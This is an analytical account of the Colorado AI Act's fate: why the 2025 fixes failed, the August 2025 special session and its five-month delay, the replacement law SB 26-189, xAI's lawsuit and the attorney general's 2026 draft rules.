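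The interruption was needed to save the rest of the session. Tuesday was the 119th of the 120 days the constitution allows, and the House had to record each calendar day separately in its journal. If members had still been sitting at 12:01 a.m., they would have been in day 120, and their next adjournment would have been *sine die*, ending the session. More than a dozen bills were still waiting for final decisions. The House speaker, Julie McCluskie, a Democrat from Dillon, stopped the debate after consulting the legislature's legal staff. She later said that the rules had gaps and ambiguities, and that she would not have interrupted a member in other circumstances.

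Even if the House had voted for the delay, the bill would still have needed a final House vote on Wednesday, and the Senate would then have had to accept the House's changes. Rodriguez was the Senate majority leader, and if L.004 was the amendment that narrowed the title, 19 of the 35 senators had voted on Tuesday for wording that excluded the delay. The Senate might still have agreed, because the six officials would have had another day to persuade legislators. But the H.001 vote suggests that the delay had a better chance in the House.

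On Wednesday, House Republicans filed a formal protest over how the night had ended. They described the treatment of Titone as "a hostile eviction" that undermined the institution, and asked the House to print the protest in its journal. McCluskie supported the request, and the House agreed 63–1. Stephen Woodrow, a Denver Democrat who had voted with Titone on H.002, cast the only vote against. All but one of the Republicans who voted on H.001 had opposed killing the bill, so they were defending a member who had just defeated something most of them wanted.

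## Why no fix passed, and whether more time would have helped

The House ran out of time on May 6, but lawmakers had already had almost a year to revise the Colorado AI Act. The people involved disagreed about why no revision had passed and whether another eleven months would have helped.

### Why SB25-318 failed

The simplest explanation is that Rodriguez was late. He had conceded in the summer of 2024 that the act needed work, but he presented his plan only at the end of the 2025 session, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Businesses then had a week to read it. The delay explains why nobody could repair the bill after the hearing, but not why the two sides disagreed. SB 26-189, the bill that finally replaced the act, came almost as late and still passed. Its sponsors released it on May 1, 2026, twelve days before that year's session had to end. By then a work group had already published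 a draft for the parties to argue over, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal newsletter. In 2025 the task force had left most of the hard questions open, and Rodriguez had to answer them himself in the bill.

Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO blamed the industry, which she said had received 90% of what it wanted. Her figure was rhetorical, and the bill's stricter disclosure rules gave companies real reasons to object. She also said that technology companies could not agree among themselves, which may be closer to the cause. If so, nobody could have accepted an offer from Rodriguez on the industry's behalf.

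Rodriguez's explanation, that neither side was happy with the bill, fits the hearing, where no witness supported it. But it does not explain why he also gave up the short delay he had brought with him. The Colorado Sun thought the Colorado Technology Association's opposition had changed his mind. He may have seen no reason to give more time to an industry that had just rejected his concessions, although he did not say so.

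Killing SB25-318 also removed the best bill for delaying the law to January 2027. SB25-322 left the same committee that day and still reached the House floor in time. If the committee had advanced SB25-318, a senator could have offered Baisley's amendment again on the floor, where all 35 senators would have voted on it instead of the committee's seven members. With the delay in a bill about the AI law, House supporters of the delay would not have needed to use a bill about discovery.

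The delay amendment might still have lost. If L.004 was the amendment that narrowed SB25-322's title to keep the delay out, the 16 senators who voted against it were two short of a majority. But some of the 19 who voted for it may have objected only to using an unrelated bill. Senators could also have cut SB25-318 down to a change of date, which would have removed most of what the technology association disliked. Rodriguez cut another bill down to a change of date in August.

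### The August 2025 special session

The forecasts made in May were first tested within four months. Polis had expected that more time would bring agreement, Titone had expected further delays and then repeal, and Rodriguez thought a later date would have changed nothing.

On August 6, Polis called a special session, mainly to close a budget gap of about $750 million caused by federal tax changes. He also put the AI law on the agenda. Senate Republican leader Paul Lundeen had wanted this since May, while his House counterpart, Rose Pugliese, had preferred to leave the subject to a task force. Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun (2025) that lawmakers "shouldn't be focusing on this in special session".

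Lawmakers introduced four competing bills. Simon, in *Colorado's AI Act*, describes Rodriguez's SB25B-004 as a rewrite built around disclosure. Another bill would have limited the act to employment and public safety, and the other two would have repealed all or nearly all of it, which Titone had warned could happen. More than 100 companies and organizations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill.

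By Sunday, August 24, a deal looked close. Rodriguez had dropped a requirement to tell people which twenty personal characteristics had most influenced a decision against them. Late that night, he offered an amendment on liability. According to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*, it would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable and removed language that protected some of them. Under joint and several liability, anyone who shares the blame for a harm can be made to pay for all of it. If the finance company with 120 employees had used its scoring model to refuse loans illegally, the software firm might have had to pay the full amount, even if the finance company was mostly at fault for setting a bad cut-off.

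The deal fell apart on Monday morning. Simon writes that Rodriguez tried to withdraw the liability amendment but was too late. Rodriguez blamed "big tech", saying that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together. But the opposition extended beyond big tech. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce welcomed the end of what it called "bad policy", and The Sum & Substance reported that public bodies had also objected.

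Rodriguez then replaced the text of SB25B-004 with a delay of the Act from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The House voted for October 1 before accepting June 30, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025). The final House vote was 48–14, and The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that all but two of the no votes came from Democrats. Titone took her name off the bill and said she would not support "kicking the can down the road".

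Three more months of discussion had not produced the agreement Polis expected, although Senator Jeff Bridges, a Democrat, said he had seen more progress in two and a half days than in the previous two and a half years. The collapse fits Rodriguez's view better. The parties disagreed about who should pay when an AI system discriminates, and a later date did not settle that. But the February deadline had not forced the compromise Titone expected either. She could answer that the deadline never had its full effect, because everyone knew lawmakers could move it.

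The delay to June 30, 2026 mattered more than its length suggests, because it gave lawmakers the full 2026 session to rewrite the act before anyone had to comply. That was much of what the May 5 letter had asked for. Simon argued at the time that the industry had gained little, since the act's contents were intact and Rodriguez had already offered a three-month delay. Simon also expected wholesale changes to become "practically impossible" so close to the new deadline, but lawmakers made them in May 2026.

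### What replaced the act

In the fall of 2025, Polis appointed a work group with members from the legislature, his office, the attorney general's office, business and other groups. It published a draft on March 17, 2026. The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Rodriguez as saying SB 26-189 was "98%" based on that draft. The Senate's business committee scheduled the first hearing for May 5, a year to the day after it killed SB25-318. This time the Colorado Hospital Association supported the bill, and the AFL-CIO's Dennis Dougherty was "cautiously optimistic". The Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments but thought the bill was about as good as it could get. The House passed it on May 9, the Senate took the final vote early on May 12, and Polis signed it on May 14.

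The signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals and replaces the 2024 provisions. It drops the terms "high-risk AI system" and "algorithmic discrimination" and regulates automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision.

| | Colorado AI Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | None, though existing anti-discrimination law still applies |
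| Risk programs and impact assessments | Deployers, with an exemption for many small ones | None |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After a decision against the consumer | Main reasons, correction of data, appeal | Description of the decision and the system's role within 30 days, correction of data, human review |
| Limit on human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
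| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with 60 days to fix most violations until 2030 |

Under the new law, the finance company no longer needs a risk program or impact assessments. It still has to tell applicants about the scoring model, explain the model's part in a refusal, and keep records for three years. The software firm has to describe the model's intended uses, known limits and types of training data. In 2025, Weiser had wanted developers to take over the impact assessments, but SB 26-189 does not require anyone to do them.

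Several clauses deal with objections from May 2025. Fraud prevention no longer counts as a consequential decision, which resolves the bankers' complaint about blocked card payments. Schools can use their existing student-records procedures, and most of the law does not apply to hospitals' decisions about care. Banks lost their general exemption, but lenders can use the notices that federal law already requires if these contain the necessary information, and insurers that follow Colorado's insurance rules still count as compliant. Consumer Finance Monitor overstated this change when it wrote that the law had eliminated the old exemptions for federally regulated companies.

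The law also resolves the dispute over liability that caused the August deal to fail. In a discrimination case under state law, developers and deployers are each responsible for their own share of the fault, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended. A company cannot use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to its supplier or customer.

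### The lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, three weeks after the work group published its draft, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver et al., 2026) summarizes the company's claims that the act compelled speech, regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

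The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24, solely on equal protection grounds. It argued that requiring a company to prevent unintended differences between groups forces it to adjust its system by race or sex, and therefore to discriminate. It also objected to an exception for systems used only to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

That same day, Weiser agreed not to enforce the act against xAI for now. According to The Gazette, xAI will ask for an injunction within 28 days after the state finishes its rules for the 2024 act or for any law that replaces it.

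The suit gave lawmakers another reason to act before June 30, but it probably had little effect on the content of the replacement law, since most of the text was already public when xAI filed. No judge has ruled on whether the 2024 act was constitutional. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), a report on a small news site, described the case as still pending in October. The new law contains neither the duty of care nor the diversity exception, so the Justice Department would need different arguments to challenge it.

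### How the predictions turned out

Agreement came a year after the May 5 letter and seven weeks before the act was due to take effect. This supports Polis's case for a delay. Without the one passed in August, the act would have taken effect on February 1, before the work group had published anything. But the terms changed as well as the date. SB25-318 had already offered to repeal the duty of care, and in 2026 Rodriguez also gave up risk programs and impact assessments. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* quotes him as saying, "Everybody lost and everybody won." He added that the consumer protections were less than he would have liked. His statement that a later date would have changed nothing was therefore too strong. He was right that the hard part was balancing the interests of business and consumers, and he made many of the concessions himself.

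Titone was right about the further delays and the repeal. Her fear that large companies would escape substantial oversight came only partly true, because the notices, corrections and human review survived. Her forecast is also hard to judge, because she had expected a delay to cause these events, but she blocked that delay and they happened anyway. She sponsored SB 26-189, as did Lindstedt, by then a senator, and seven of the ten Democrats who had sided with Titone and Zokaie in the last vote of May 6, 2025.

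The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the date in the May 5 letter. The Gazette reported that the sponsors chose a later start to give the attorney general time to write rules. The letter may have had a less direct influence by helping to make the date familiar.

No one can say whether the 2024 act would have been as costly as companies feared or as useful as its supporters hoped, because no company ever had to write an impact assessment under it and no applicant could use its right of appeal. The closest thing to evidence of harm concerns businesses waiting for the act to take effect. Jonathan Singer of the Boulder Chamber, a business group, told The Sum & Substance in August 2025 that some businesses were pausing expansions and rethinking moves to Colorado until lawmakers eased the rules. He had heard this from the businesses, which stood to benefit from easier rules.

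### The rules for January 2027

SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027. The rules must cover what companies have to explain after a decision against a consumer, as well as correction and human review. Attorney General Weiser's office published a draft on August 11, 2026.

The draft reopened an old task force argument about how much an AI system must contribute to a decision before the law applies. An output does not count if it is only a *de minimis*, or negligible, factor. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of that term. Under the first, a factor is de minimis only if its effect is trivial. Under the second, a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", and it may be de minimis if other information played a significantly larger role. The phrase "substantial factor" comes from the 2024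 act, and executives had complained about it.

Suppose a loan officer at the finance company studies an applicant's income and debts, gives some weight to the score, and refuses the loan. The first reading would probably cover that refusal, but the second might not, so the applicant could lose the right to an explanation. The office chose the second reading in a revised draft dated October 6, according to Crenshaw (2026), who commented on the draft for the US Chamber of Commerce.

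Other parts of the rules are stricter than the statute. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reported that companies would have to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and that vaguely citing "internal policies" would not be enough. Crenshaw objected that the October draft also required companies to name each source of personal data, although the statute mentions only types, categories and sources.

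At the public hearing on October 26, business groups from technology, banking and other industries again asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The US Chamber wanted the rules' duties to start at least twelve months after the final version appears, which would mean late 2027 at the earliest. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that such a promise does not bind the office later, and that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they had to follow them. That is a fair complaint about the rules, although the statute's main duties have been public since May.

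Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay had asked the office to close loopholes in the statute. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified at the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility, EPIC reported two days later.

Weiser does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December 2026. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) wrote that the law would take effect on January 1 if he finished the rules by then, but the signed text contains no such condition. If the rules are late, companies will still have to give the notices and explanations the statute requires.
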